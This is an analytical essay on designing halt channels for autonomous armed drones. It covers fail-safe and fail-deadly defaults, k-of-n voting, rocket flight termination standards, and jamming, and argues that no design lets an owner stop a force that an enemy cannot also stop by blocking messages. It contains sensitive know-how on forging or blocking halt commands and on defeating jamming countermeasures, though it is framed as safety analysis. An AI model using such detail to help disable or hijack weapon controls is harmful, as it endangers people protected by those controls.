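The Patriot computer considered the Tornado's flight profile as well as its missing reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent towards its base met them. The crew had about a minute to decide and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace, because the battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The comparison with a halt receiver is therefore limited, but in both cases a machine treats anything it cannot verify as suspect, and a hidden fault can make a friendly aircraft or a genuine halt command fail verification.

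The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking each aircraft's IFF with a challenge and reply after take-off, and changing the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. A drone's owner could similarly test its halt receiver by sending a harmless authenticated message that the drone has to acknowledge. A drone with the wrong key would not reply, so the owner could find the fault before needing to send a halt. However, each reply would help the enemy locate the drone, and a successful test would not show whether a halt could get through a jammer switched on later.

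A drone that ignores an unverified halt continues an attack its owner has already ordered. In a fail-deadly system, failure or silence triggers or permits an attack. By most accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the 1980s, was partly fail-deadly. Leaders would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the high command were dead, officers in a protected bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. Silence plays a weaker role in Britain's system of letters of last resort. Each missile submarine carries arming material in safes and a letter from the prime minister on when to use the weapons. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the government worried that under the American arrangement a submarine commander could not arm his missiles if the president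 and his successors were dead. The boat's officers still have to agree to fire, and the letter may tell them not to. Both systems are meant to deter an enemy from trying to prevent retaliation by destroying the leadership. Drones with a fail-deadly default would similarly discourage jamming, but a broken antenna could also start an attack.

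## Fail-operational: keeping the weapon working or keeping the halt working

A fail-safe drone stops when its link fails, and a fail-secure drone keeps fighting when it cannot verify that a halt command is genuine. A fault or a jammer can therefore deprive the owner of the weapon in the first design and of the ability to halt it in the second. A third approach, which safety engineers call fail-operational, is to install enough spare equipment that the system still performs its function after a stated number of failures. The term means little unless both the function and the number are specified.

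### Landing in fog

An airliner fifty feet above a runway in thick fog has no safe state it can reach immediately. The pilots cannot see the ground, and climbing away takes seconds they may not have if the aircraft has begun to veer. For landings in the worst visibility, regulators therefore want an automatic system that can finish the landing even if part of the system fails. In slightly better visibility they accept a fail-passive system, in which the autopilot disconnects after a fault without pushing the aircraft off its path, and the pilots take over.

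The difference is mostly the number of autopilots. If an aircraft has two, and one commands nose up while the other commands nose down, comparing them reveals that one is wrong but not which one, so both have to disconnect. With three, the system can follow the two that agree and disconnect the third, which engineers call voting. The British Trident airliner, which entered service in 1964, had three such channels. Some later aircraft carry two pairs of computers instead. Each pair disconnects if its members disagree, and the other pair completes the landing.

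NASA applied a "fail-operational/fail-safe" rule to the Space Shuttle. After one failure in a vital system the crew could continue the mission, and after a second they could still come home. Four computers ran the same flight software and checked one another's output. A fifth ran a separately written program, in case an error in the shared software stopped all four. Adding this computer also meant that a launch could be halted when no part had broken. At the first launch attempt, in April 1981, the fifth computer's timing did not match that of the other four, and NASA postponed the launch for two days.

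NASA worried about the shared software because redundancy, the use of more parts than the job needs, doesn't protect against a common-cause failure, which makes the parts fail together. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two identical units to measure its motion. Less than forty seconds into the flight, both tried to store a number too large for the space reserved for it, and they shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The guidance computer treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over, and the rocket began to break up. Its automatic destruct system worked correctly, triggered by the boosters tearing away.

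### Which function survives

If a ministry orders drones that are "fail-operational on loss of the data link", the manufacturer could reasonably deliver drones that keep finding and attacking vehicles after the link is lost, using navigation that works without satellite signals and targeting software that needs no human. An army under heavy jamming has good reason to want these drones. But if the jamming also blocks a ceasefire order, the drones will keep attacking because of the feature the ministry ordered.

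The ministry might instead have wanted the halt channel to be fail-operational, so that the order to stop still arrives after some of the routes to the drones have failed. Suppose the drones can receive a halt by direct radio, by satellite and through a relay aircraft. If a jammer blocks the direct radio and the relay aircraft has left to refuel, the satellite can still deliver the order. A contract for this would specify the halt as the function that must keep working, for example by requiring that a valid halt still reach the firing circuit within ten seconds after the loss of any two routes.

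A drone can have both a fail-operational weapon and a fail-operational halt channel. It then fights on without a working halt only if every halt route fails, which redundancy makes less likely. The danger comes from improving the weapon alone. A remotely piloted drone that cannot aim without its pilot's video has a crude built-in halt, because it stops being dangerous within seconds of losing the link. If its owner adds on-board targeting but keeps the same single radio, that accidental halt disappears and nothing replaces it.

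The halt equipment also has to outlast the weapon. If the halt receiver runs on its own battery for 30 minutes and the drone can fly and shoot for 50, operators can't halt it during the last 20. Running the receiver from the drone's main battery avoids this, but then any fault that cuts power to the receiver must also cut power to the firing circuit.

### How many paths must agree

An owner with several paths to a drone must decide how many of them have to carry a halt before the drone obeys. A path here means everything between the owner and the firing circuit, including its own transmitter, receiver and key. Engineers call a rule that requires at least k of n paths "k of n".

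When a halt needs k of n paths to carry it, an enemy must capture k paths to forge one. To block one, the enemy must suppress n − k + 1 paths, which leaves only k − 1 working. The two numbers add up to n + 1 whatever the value of k.

With five paths, the number an enemy must capture to forge a halt and the number it must suppress to block one add up to six. If any one path can trigger a halt, the enemy can forge one by capturing a single path but must suppress all five to block it. Requiring all five to agree reverses these numbers. For a fixed number of paths, changing the rule to make forging harder by one path makes blocking easier by one. Only adding paths can make both attacks harder, and it takes two extra paths to make each harder by one.

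Accidents involve a similar trade-off. Suppose each path has a 1% chance of losing a genuine halt and a 1% chance of delivering one that nobody sent, and that the paths fail independently. Under 1 of 2, the drone misses a halt only if both paths lose it, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. It halts falsely if either path delivers a false halt, with a probability of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Under 2 of 2, the chance of a missed halt is 1.99% and the chance of a false one is 0.01%. Under 2 of 3, at least two of the three paths must fail in the same way, so each kind of error has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.0298%.

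| Rule | Missed halt | False halt | Paths to capture to forge | Paths to suppress to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0298% | 0.0298% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 3 | 3 |

Moving from 1 of 2 to 2 of 3 triples the chance of a missed halt but cuts the chance of a false one by a factor of about 67. Designers of industrial shutdown systems often choose 2 of 3 because both missed and needless shutdowns are expensive.

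The total of n + 1 assumes that a drone trusts a message because of the path it came by. If the owner attaches an authentication tag, and the relay aircraft and satellite pass the message along without holding the key, an enemy who captures them can block the message but cannot forge one. The drone can then safely obey a halt that arrives by any one route. The same trade-off between forgery and blocking now applies to the keys. If a halt needs tags from two of three officers, a thief must steal two keys to forge it, and an enemy can block it by killing or cutting off two officers.

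### When the paths fail together

The percentages in the table assume that the paths fail independently, and even a small shared cause makes them too low. Suppose a tenth of each path's failures come from something that disables every path at once, such as a bad software update. The chance of a missed halt then rises from 0.01% to about 0.11% under 1 of 2, and is about 0.12% under 2 of 3 and 0.10% under 3 of 5. Adding paths cannot bring the figure below the 0.1% that comes from the shared cause, so the owner would do better to remove that cause.

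An attacker deliberately looks for shared causes of failure. The direct radio, satellite receiver and relay receiver may sit a few centimetres apart on the drone, where one powerful jammer nearby can drown out all three. A technician's laptop may hold the keys for every path. Resistance to attack depends on how many separate operations the attacker has to carry out. Three paths that one jammer can block count as one path against blocking, and three paths whose keys can be stolen together count as one against forging. Using different frequencies, suppliers and key stores helps only if the attacker then needs different equipment or accomplices.

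The safety controllers targeted in the 2017 Triton attack each have three processors that check one another. Investigators found that the plant shut down after the processors' copies of the program failed a comparison. The redundancy exposed the attack but did not keep the attackers out, because they had taken over the engineering workstation that could write to all three processors.

Aircraft designers also have systems drop a failed channel and let the remaining channels vote among themselves, which becomes dangerous when an enemy is present. Suppose a drone normally halts when two of its three paths command it to, but obeys a single path once the other two go silent. An enemy with one stolen key could jam two paths and stop the drone through the third. If the drone always requires two paths, one stolen key is never enough to stop it, but jamming two paths blocks the halt.

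### Flight termination on test ranges

Missile and rocket test ranges have long used halt channels that must work even while the vehicle is breaking up. A test vehicle that veers off course could hit a town, so ranges require a flight termination system, usually explosive charges that split the motor or tanks, or valves that shut off the engine. An officer tracks the vehicle and ends the flight by radio if it heads for a protected area. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, its two solid boosters kept flying uncontrolled until the range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later. These systems are used on test and space launches, but not on operational nuclear missiles.

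The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), the shared rulebook of American test ranges, requires the halt channel to be fail-operational, meaning that no single failure may disable it. The channel must have two separate sets of receivers, batteries, cables and connectors, on opposite sides of the vehicle where possible, so that one fire or explosion is unlikely to destroy both. It must not depend on any other system on the vehicle, and it must keep working while the vehicle is breaking up. The radio signal must arrive with about sixteen times the power the receiver needs, over 95% of the directions around the vehicle. The software may contain no undocumented features, and people independent of its developers must check it.

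Authority over the channel is also separate. The range's own safety staff operate the termination console, and the organisation flying the vehicle, which has the strongest interest in continuing the flight, may not activate anything without the safety staff's approval.

The standard requires a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence, which means engineers must be 95% sure that the system fails no more than once in a thousand uses. Proving this by trial alone would take about 3,000 consecutive successes, since a system that worked only 99.9% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing that many. No programme can destroy 3,000 rockets in testing, so the Range Commanders Council treats the requirement as met if the makers follow its design rules and the system passes the prescribed tests. The figure is therefore a target that good practice is supposed to reach, and few flights test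 it directly.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American commercial launches, applied the same figure to ground equipment in the 2008 edition of its launch rules. The command system, from the officer's switch to the transmitting antenna, had to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. The probability of an unwanted command during a flight had to be under 1 in 10 million. No single failure could block or send a termination command, and a second transmitter had to take over automatically if the first began to fail. The rules also covered any air conditioning the transmitters depended on.

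If the ground and airborne halves each just met 0.999 reliability, a termination command would fail about once in 500 attempts. The figure of 1 in 10 million for false halts applies to every flight, while 0.999 applies only to flights that somebody tries to stop, so the two can't be compared directly. If one flight in twenty needed stopping, ground equipment that just met both figures would cause a missed halt once in 20,000 flights and a false halt once in 10 million. Neither figure covers an officer who misjudges the track or an intruder who reaches the console.

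The FAA removed Part 417 on 10 March 2026, the day after the last licences issued under it expired, according to its *Legacy Regulations*. Its replacement, Part 450, had run alongside it for five years, the FAA notes, and gives operators more freedom in how they achieve safety. Part 450 keeps the reliability requirement of 0.999 at 95% confidence for flight safety systems that guard against the most harmful accidents. An FAA circular in the Federal Register (2025) describes one accepted way of meeting the design rules for single-use systems and allows operators to propose others.

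### A termination that silence can trigger

A range may also allow the vehicle to destroy itself when its power drops or it loses contact. Under the 2025 standard, this "fail-safe" sends the arm and terminate signals on board if the supply voltage stays too low for a set time, or if a monitoring tone or message from the ground is absent for too long. How long the signal may be absent depends on how quickly the vehicle could become dangerous. Designers like the option partly because it relaxes the demands on other parts. The battery, for example, no longer has to be nearly perfect, because the flight ends if it dies.

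The two receivers then use different voting rules for a command and for a loss of signal or power. A valid termination command through either receiver ends the flight (1 of 2). When both receivers have the fail-safe switched on, such a loss ends the flight only if both detect it (2 of 2). Each receiver sends the other an inhibiting signal while it detects nothing wrong, and the standard forbids this arrangement from blocking a commanded termination. With the 1% error rates used above, the range would miss 0.01% of real commands, and faults in the receivers would cause a false termination on 0.01% of flights.

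This makes sense because a fault can easily silence one receiver but is unlikely to make it produce a correct sequence of commands. It does not help if the ground transmitter fails or somebody jams the frequency, because both receivers then lose the signal together. The organisation flying the vehicle has to accept that risk formally, and termination is irrevocable. A human operator can also cause a false halt. In May 2017 safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket, launched from New Zealand, after misconfigured ground equipment cut off its tracking data, although the rocket was flying normally.

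Remotely piloted aircraft are the closest to the forty drones. Under the standard, an aircraft without an autopilot must become unable to glide when it loses its control link, so that it falls inside the area the range has cleared. An aircraft with an autopilot needs a separate termination link that the control link cannot override. Designers may set the fail-safe to act only when both links are lost, but the Range Commanders Council warns them to look for faults that could stop the aircraft from recognising the loss. For example, if a receiver kept repeating the last good message, the aircraft would not detect that the link was lost and would fly on.

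Frontline drones could safely use the separate link and give it priority over ordinary control, but not the same response to a lost signal, because an enemy could trigger it by jamming.

### Protecting the command from forgery

Basic range receivers respond to combinations of audio tones on a radio carrier, commonly at 421, 425 or 428 MHz. One pair of tones arms the system, and a different pair terminates the flight, but only after the arm command. The receiver must ignore other combinations, noise and stray transmissions. This prevents accidental activation, but the logic is public and the tones don't show who sent them. The receiver has to reject an interfering signal only if that signal has less than 80% of the genuine signal's power. Against a stronger signal, the range has to rely on its powerful transmitters and on keeping other people off the frequency.

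Enhanced receivers use a digital message instead of tones, so the range can add a code that outsiders cannot imitate. The message format is in a separate document that only people with the right credentials can read. The 2025 edition also deleted its sections on "high-alphabet" receivers, an older secure type that recognises a coded sequence of tone pairs. The ranges therefore publish least about the part of the design that matters most for protecting a military halt channel against an enemy.

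### Termination without a radio command

American space launches are moving from radio destruct commands to autonomous flight safety systems. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* page, a guide for launch companies, gives 1 October 2025 as the deadline for space launch users of the two main American ranges to switch. The Air Force Safety Center's *Vandenberg Safety Team Earns Highest Rating, Sets Standard for Space Launch Safety* describes the change as a mandate for most launch vehicles. Under an older plan reported by Defense Daily, the ranges would support radio destruct for existing test programmes until October 2030.

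An autonomous system carries limits that safety staff approved before launch, such as lines on a map and a range of acceptable speeds. In flight, an onboard unit compares these limits with the vehicle's measured position and velocity, and fires the charges if the vehicle crosses a limit, behaves erratically or breaks up. The 2025 standard requires at least two independent tracking sources, typically satellite navigation and an inertial unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Tracking gaps may last no more than three seconds, and no single fault may be able to produce an undetected false position. A separate circuit can end the flight if the processors stop working.

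The ranges wanted the change mainly to save money and launch more often. General Stephen Purdy, then commander of the Florida range, estimated that a launch with radio destruct uses about 16 range systems and an autonomous one about five, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. On an autonomous launch, the ground transmitters cannot terminate the rocket and no officer has that task, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *New automated system ensures launch safety*. An enemy would therefore have no command to forge or block, but could still target satellite navigation signals and the limits loaded before launch.

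An autonomous system can still halt a flight wrongly or too late. In March 2024 the first Kairos rocket, built by the Japanese company Space One, destroyed itself about five seconds after lift-off. Its engineers had predicted a slightly higher speed than the rocket reached, and the system treated the difference as a malfunction. When SpaceX's first full Starship lost control in April 2023, the autonomous system fired its detonators as intended, but the vehicle broke up only after an unexpected delay of around 40 seconds. The system's two tracking sources and duplicate detonators did not prevent the delay because the charges were too weak.

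Autonomous termination suits rockets because a rocket can measure the conditions for stopping, such as its distance from a line. The owner of the forty drones can load similar limits, so that a drone stops attacking if it leaves its sector. But the reason for stopping at noon is an agreement between two governments, which a drone's sensors cannot detect. Unless the owner programmed the drones in advance to stop at noon, the order still has to reach them.

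## Can a force be stoppable by its owner and not by its enemy?

An owner can make an order like the noon ceasefire take effect in two basic ways. In a stop-on-command design, a drone keeps attacking until it receives a valid halt. In a run-on-permission design, it attacks only while it keeps receiving valid permission, so the owner stops it by no longer sending permission.

*Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a stop-on-command system that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory built for test flights of up to eight drones. When the operator flips a switch, a radio unit on the drone cuts the power to its flight controller, and the drone crashes. The ground station also calls each drone about seven times a second. If a drone misses fifteen calls in a row, which takes just over two seconds, its light on the operator's panel goes out to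 show that the link is down. If the radio unit loses power or contact, the drone keeps flying and the operator can no longer use the switch to stop it. Each order is one byte long, too short to carry an authentication tag. These choices are reasonable on a closed test range, where a needless halt destroys a drone and nobody is likely to be forging orders or jamming the link.

After the Islamic State captured American-made tanks and helicopters at Mosul in 2014, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, proposed a form of run on permission. In Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, he suggested giving weapons an expiry date, after which they would work only if they received a coded renewal signal from a satellite. He worried that an enemy might hack an ordinary kill switch and turn off weapons their owner still held. With a renewal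 signal, he told Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, a hacker could at most keep a weapon running past its date. He was right that a forged renewal could not turn a weapon off, but an enemy can still do so by blocking the real one.

| Event | Stop on command | Run on permission |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy forges a halt | The drone stops (false halt) | Nothing, because the design has no halt message |
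| The enemy forges a permission | Nothing, because the drone needs no permission | The drone continues after its owner has stopped sending (missed halt) |
| The enemy blocks every message | The drone continues, which is a missed halt if the owner wants it to stop | The drone stops when its last permission runs out, which is a false halt if the owner wants it to continue |
| The link goes silent by accident | Same as blocking | Same as blocking |

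Authentication guards against forged stop commands and forged permissions unless somebody steals the key. A thief can stop a stop-on-command drone, but can only keep a run-on-permission drone going. Blocking the signal requires no key, and it prevents the owner from stopping a stop-on-command drone and lets the enemy stop a run-on-permission drone.

*Kill Switches for Weapons* (Schneier, 2014), a post on a security blog, linked to Zittrain's article. A commenter calling himself john schilling raised this dilemma there when he attacked the related idea of missiles that work only where satellite navigation places them in a permitted region. If the missile is fail-safe, he wrote, the enemy can disable it with a jammer. If it is fail-deadly, a terrorist can buy a jammer at a truck stop and use the missile in Newark. His comment does not settle whether a cleverer design could avoid both outcomes,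 but for orders sent to a machine, three premises are enough to show that no design can.

### The argument

Let T be some length of time, for example 30 minutes.

1. The enemy can keep every message from the owner from reaching the drone for a time T.
2. While the enemy does so, the drone receives the same inputs whether its owner wants it to stop or to continue.
3. The owner must be able to stop the drone within T even while the enemy is blocking every message.

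It follows that an enemy who blocks the drone for T stops it, whatever its owner wants.

Suppose two days on the front with the forty drones are identical until 11:50, when on both days a jammer starts up and blocks every message for half an hour. The governments then sign the ceasefire on one day, while on the other the talks collapse. On the ceasefire day the owner wants the drones to stop, so by the third premise they must hold their fire by 12:20. On the other day, each drone's receiver picks up the same noise, its clock shows the same time and its camera sees the same road. Its software produces the same action from the same inputs, so the drones also hold their fire by 12:20, while an armoured column drives towards the infantry below. The enemy can stop the drones this way on any morning by jamming for half an hour.

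Better software does not help, because it has only the same inputs. Sending the order early helps only if the owner has already decided. If headquarters tells the drones at ten o'clock to stop at noon unless it cancels the order, they will stop at noon however heavily the enemy jams them. But if the talks collapse before noon, headquarters has to cancel the halt, and the enemy can cause a false halt by jamming the cancellation.

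A designer might instead make the drones' response to silence random, so that the enemy cannot count on it. A drone that hears nothing then stops within T with some probability p, which is the same on both days because the drone cannot tell them apart. Under total blocking, a drone is therefore as likely to stop when its owner wants it to as when only the enemy does. The chance of a missed halt is 1 − p and the chance of a false halt is p, so these always add up to 100%. If p is 75%, about thirty of the forty drones stop on either day. After the ceasefire, the other ten can still fire up to 40 missiles, and on the day the talks collapse, the infantry has ten drones above it instead of forty.

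Jamming rarely blocks every message. Suppose that a message from the owner has probability r of reaching a drone within T, whether it is a halt or a permission, because the jammer cannot tell them apart. A drone that receives a message obeys it, and a drone that receives nothing stops with probability p. The drone therefore stops with probability r + (1 − r)p when the owner wants it to stop and (1 − r)p when the owner wants it to continue, a difference of r. With r at 60%, the forty drones behave on average as follows.

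| Chance that a drone stops when it hears nothing | Drones that stop when the owner wants a halt | Drones that stop when the owner wants to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 |
| 50% | 32 | 8 |
| 100% | 40 | 16 |

In every row the difference is 24 drones, or 60% of the 40. The owner can trade missed halts for false ones by choosing how the drones respond to silence, but it can widen the gap between its own power to stop the force and the enemy's only by getting more messages through.

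### Getting a message through a jammer

A halt command is easier to get through jamming than most military messages because it is short. C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons think about electronic warfare* (2018) reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told developers of drone swarms for jammed areas to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, which is far too slow for good video. A halt command with a 128-bit authentication tag, a time and a list of the drones concerned might need 200 bits, which would take four thousandths of a second to send at that speed.

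The owner can also send those bits slowly and use the spare capacity to resist jamming. In spread-spectrum radio, the transmitter spreads a message over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs, following a pattern that only it and the receiver know. The receiver uses the pattern to recombine the signal, while the jammer's noise stays spread out. The advantage is roughly the width of the band divided by the bit rate. If headquarters takes ten seconds to send 200 bits over a band of 20 megahertz, the ratio is one million. Allowing a factor of ten for reliable reception, the drone can read the halt through noise 100,000 times stronger than the signal. Video at two million bits per second over the same band has a ratio of only ten, so it fails once the noise is as strong as the signal. A drone whose pilot has lost the video may therefore still receive a halt.

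A jammer can be much closer to the drone than headquarters is. Radio power falls with the square of distance in open air, so if headquarters is 100 kilometres away, the signal from a jammer of equal power one kilometre from the drone arrives 10,000 times stronger. The slow halt still gets through at that ratio, but at 100 metres the jammer's signal is a million times stronger and blocks it. The jammer starts to block the halt at about 300 metres, or at about three kilometres if it has a hundred times the power of the headquarters transmitter. Spread spectrum therefore makes the enemy use more jammers or stronger ones. The enemy can also capture a drone, extract the pattern and use it against the other drones, unless each drone has its own.

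Antennas can also help. Behzadan describes arrays that detect the direction of a jammer's signal and block almost all reception from that direction. An attacker can respond by imitating a friendly transmitter's waveform, or by moving several jammers around until the drones also block signals from their own side. Behzadan proposes these attacks as research topics but did not test them.

An owner can also use links of different kinds, so that the enemy needs different equipment to block each one. *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (2026) tested a wheeled robot that listened for jamming and switched to another link when it detected it. The robot recovered in 141 milliseconds on average, and its path error was 78.9% smaller than when it tried to reconnect in the ordinary way. However, the paper tested only one robot against a jammer that transmitted continuously,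 and left jammers that follow the robot from band to band for later work.

Radio jamming doesn't affect a cable. Both sides in Ukraine fly small drones that trail an optical fibre back to the operator. The fibre limits the drone's range, and a branch or a passing vehicle can break it, cutting the drone off from its operator. But the enemy has to break each fibre separately, whereas one jammer might cut off forty radio-controlled drones at once.

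A person next to a machine can stop it without a communication link. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* notes that after American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the crews could disable the system by hand, and that a software kill switch helps only if the communication links still work. A guard can also disable an armed robot at a depot gate by hand. Nobody can do this to a drone in flight, but drones have to land. If a battery lasts 50 minutes, a ground crew that has heard about the ceasefire by telephone can choose not to relaunch them, and a jammer at the front cannot prevent this. Over periods longer than one flight, the owner can therefore stop the force and the jammer cannot, though attacks may continue for up to 50 minutes after the noon ceasefire.

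This works only if the drones come back. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on automation and nuclear weapons, warns that programming an aircraft to fly home when it loses its link cannot always guarantee control, and cites an American RQ-170 stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011. Missiles and one-way attack drones never return to a crew.

None of these measures guarantees that a message will arrive. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2024) argues that the American military will find no "silver bullet" against jamming, that the jammers will sometimes win, and that the military therefore needs machines that can decide for themselves whom to attack. Such machines would keep working under jamming, but their owner would have no way to stop them while it lasted.

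### Recognising a jammer

A drone's receiver can often distinguish jamming from an ordinary loss of signal, because a jammer raises the noise level and a dead transmitter does not. Designers could therefore have the drones hold their fire when they lose the signal without detecting jamming, and keep attacking when they detect it. The drones would then stop if the transmitter at headquarters broke down, but an enemy would gain nothing by jamming them.

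Suppose a drone needs continued permission to attack when its channel is clear, but under jamming keeps attacking until it receives a stop command. If the jammer is running both on the day of the ceasefire and on the day the talks collapse, the drone correctly detects jamming on both days and keeps attacking on both, so the rule does not help its owner enforce the ceasefire. The enemy may also be able to stop the drones by silencing the channel. If headquarters has only one transmitter, a shell that destroys it leaves the channel clear but silent, and the drones stop.

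The drone's other sensors might provide a clue to what its owner wants, but it must be a clue that the enemy can neither hide nor fake. The enemy's guns falling silent at noon on the day of the ceasefire would not be enough, because the enemy can stop firing on any day, just as it could light a ceasefire beacon. The owner's infantry could give a suitable clue, for instance by laying out coloured panels in a pattern that changes daily. The panels would be another link from the owner, which the enemy would have to find and block separately.

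### Accepting missed halts

An owner can give up the requirement that the drones stop even when all signals are blocked, and instead stop them on command through a fail-secure receiver. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) similarly argued that a secret code could keep an enemy from destroying nuclear missiles in flight.

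This suits an owner who expects to need the halt mainly when nobody is jamming, for example after finding a software fault. It works badly for the ceasefire, because a company that has been jamming the drones all day is likely to still be jamming them at noon. Removing the link altogether takes the same approach further. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that this closes some, though not all, of a hacker's routes into an uncrewed aircraft, and that the owner can no longer recall it.

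Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues for the opposite choice in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He wants a weapon to lose permissions immediately when its datalink, navigation or sensors degrade, and to regain them only after lasting evidence of recovery. He raises the objection that an enemy who knows this will "jam continuously and create sanctuary", and answers that leaving the weapon with full authority does not defeat jamming either and only "converts uncertainty into permission". He proposes that a jammed weapon lose only the permissions that depend on what the jammer has disrupted. It might keep flying, tracking and relaying data, and might still attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agree.

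Oktenli's proposal reduces what the enemy gains from jamming, but the dilemma remains for each function. A jammer can block an order to stop attacking tanks if the weapon may still attack them while jammed, and it protects the tanks if the weapon may not. Oktenli rightly warns that a weapon which regains full permission after one clean signal lets an enemy control it with intermittent interference. But if the weapon needed thirty seconds of clean reception, an enemy could keep it suspended with a one-second burst every half minute. Permissions that stay valid for some minutes are less vulnerable to this, because a short message can get through between bursts, but they also let a weapon fight for longer after its owner wants it to stop.

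### Would an enemy block a halt it wants?

The argument allows the enemy to block messages at any time, but an enemy under attack would want the noon halt to arrive. If it knows that the drones obey only authenticated halts and ignore silence, it has no reason to jam them at noon, because that would only prolong the attacks on its own vehicles. It also cannot forge a halt at ten. On this view, an authenticated stop-on-command design would give the owner everything it needs. The objection does not break the argument's logic, but it means that the owner could give up the ability to stop the drones when messages are blocked and lose little.

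Relying on the enemy to let a halt signal through works best when the enemy is a single, well-informed party that controls every jammer on the front. A company in a trench cannot tell a halt from an order to attack, because both are encrypted bursts on the same frequencies. Its commander would have to switch the jammer off before the halt was due and trust that it was coming. The two governments could instead agree to keep one frequency clear for halts only. The enemy would lose little by this if the drones needed no link to attack, but jammers that cover a wide band would have to leave a gap, and every company would need to know about it. A third party that wants the war to continue would have no reason to respect the agreement.

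The objection also applies only to halts that the enemy wants. An owner may need to stop its drones because a software fault or a hack has made them attack its own infantry. The enemy would then want to block the halt. Defense One warns of mass fratricide if many autonomous weapons malfunction together. An owner who relies on the enemy wanting the halt has no protection in this case, and the enemy's existing jamming may be enough to block the order.

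### The Two Generals problem

A well-known result in computer science shows that two parties cannot guarantee they will act together if their messages may be lost. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy army. They win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. If the first general proposes attacking at dawn, he does not know whether the proposal arrived. The second can send a confirmation, but then does not know whether it arrived, and every further confirmation has the same problem. *The Two Generals' Problem*, by schonfinkel, traces the first formulation to Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber in 1975.

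In a university lecture, Kuhn (2015) defines the two generals problem precisely. Each general starts with a plan to attack or retreat. After a limited number of messages, both must decide, and their decisions must match. If both start with the same plan and every message arrives, they must follow that plan.

No procedure can guarantee that two generals follow a shared plan if messages can be lost. The proof starts with two generals who both plan to attack, receive every message and attack. If the last message is lost, its sender cannot tell and still attacks, so the other general must attack too. Repeating this step for each earlier message shows that both must attack even if no messages arrive. If one of them had instead planned to retreat, the other would not know and would still attack, so the first must attack as well. The same reasoning applies when the second general's plan is also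 changed to retreat. The messages can then be restored one by one, and at each step both generals must still attack. They therefore attack even when both plan to retreat and every message arrives, which breaks the rule that they follow a shared plan.

The halt argument, like the generals' problem, relies on the fact that a party must act the same way in two situations it cannot tell apart. The generals have to agree, and each needs to know what the other will do. Their problem has no guaranteed solution even if most messages arrive, because any particular message might not. The owner of the drones has already decided, so a single halt that gets through is enough, even if headquarters never learns that it arrived. The halt argument therefore needs a stronger assumption, that the enemy can block every message for the whole of T.

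The generals' difficulty returns if headquarters has to act on the halt. Before it sends an ambulance convoy across the drones' sector, it needs to know the drones have stopped. A drone that does not reply may never have received the halt, or it may have stopped and its reply was lost. Headquarters can wait for acknowledgements and treat any drone that has not replied as still dangerous.

Halpern and Moses proved in 1990 that the generals can coordinate if messages are sure to arrive within a known time, but not if messages may take arbitrarily long, as *Review common knowledge part 3* explains. The same guarantee would also solve the halt problem. If at least one permission were certain to reach each drone every 20 minutes, however hard the enemy jammed, the owner could let the drones run for 20 minutes on each permission. Jamming would never stop them, and the owner could stop them within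 20 minutes by sending no more permissions.

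## Permissions that expire and weapons that switch themselves off

No radio link can guarantee a message every 20 minutes against a determined jammer, but an owner can choose the timeout, T, which is how long a drone may continue after its last valid permission. If T is one second, almost any interruption stops the drone. This is the strictest form of run-on-permission design. If T is longer than the drone can fly, losing contact never stops it, so the owner can stop it only by sending a halt command, as in a stop-on-command design. For a drone whose battery lasts 50 minutes, every T above 50 minutes has the same effect.

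### Working out the times

Suppose headquarters sends a renewal every 5 minutes (m), and each renewal lets a drone attack for 30 minutes from the moment of sending (T). If headquarters decides to stop the drones just after sending a renewal, they can keep attacking for 30 minutes. If it decides just before the next one is due, they can keep attacking for only 25, because the last renewal is already 5 minutes old. The wait is therefore between T − m and T.

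The same calculation applies to an enemy who tries to stop the drones by jamming because, as in the impossibility argument, a drone cannot tell withheld renewals from blocked ones. The jamming must continue without a break for 30 minutes if it starts just after a renewal, or 25 minutes if it starts just before one.

| Permission lasts (T) | Renewal every (m) | Owner's longest wait | Distance flown in that time at 100 km/h | Unbroken blocking that stops the drone |
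|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 30 seconds | 3 minutes | 5 km | 2.5 to 3 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 50 km | 25 to 30 minutes |
| 3 hours | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 300 km | 2.5 to 3 hours |

On the middle setting, a drone can fly 50 kilometres after its owner decides to stop it and end up far outside its patrol sector, unless another limit keeps it inside.

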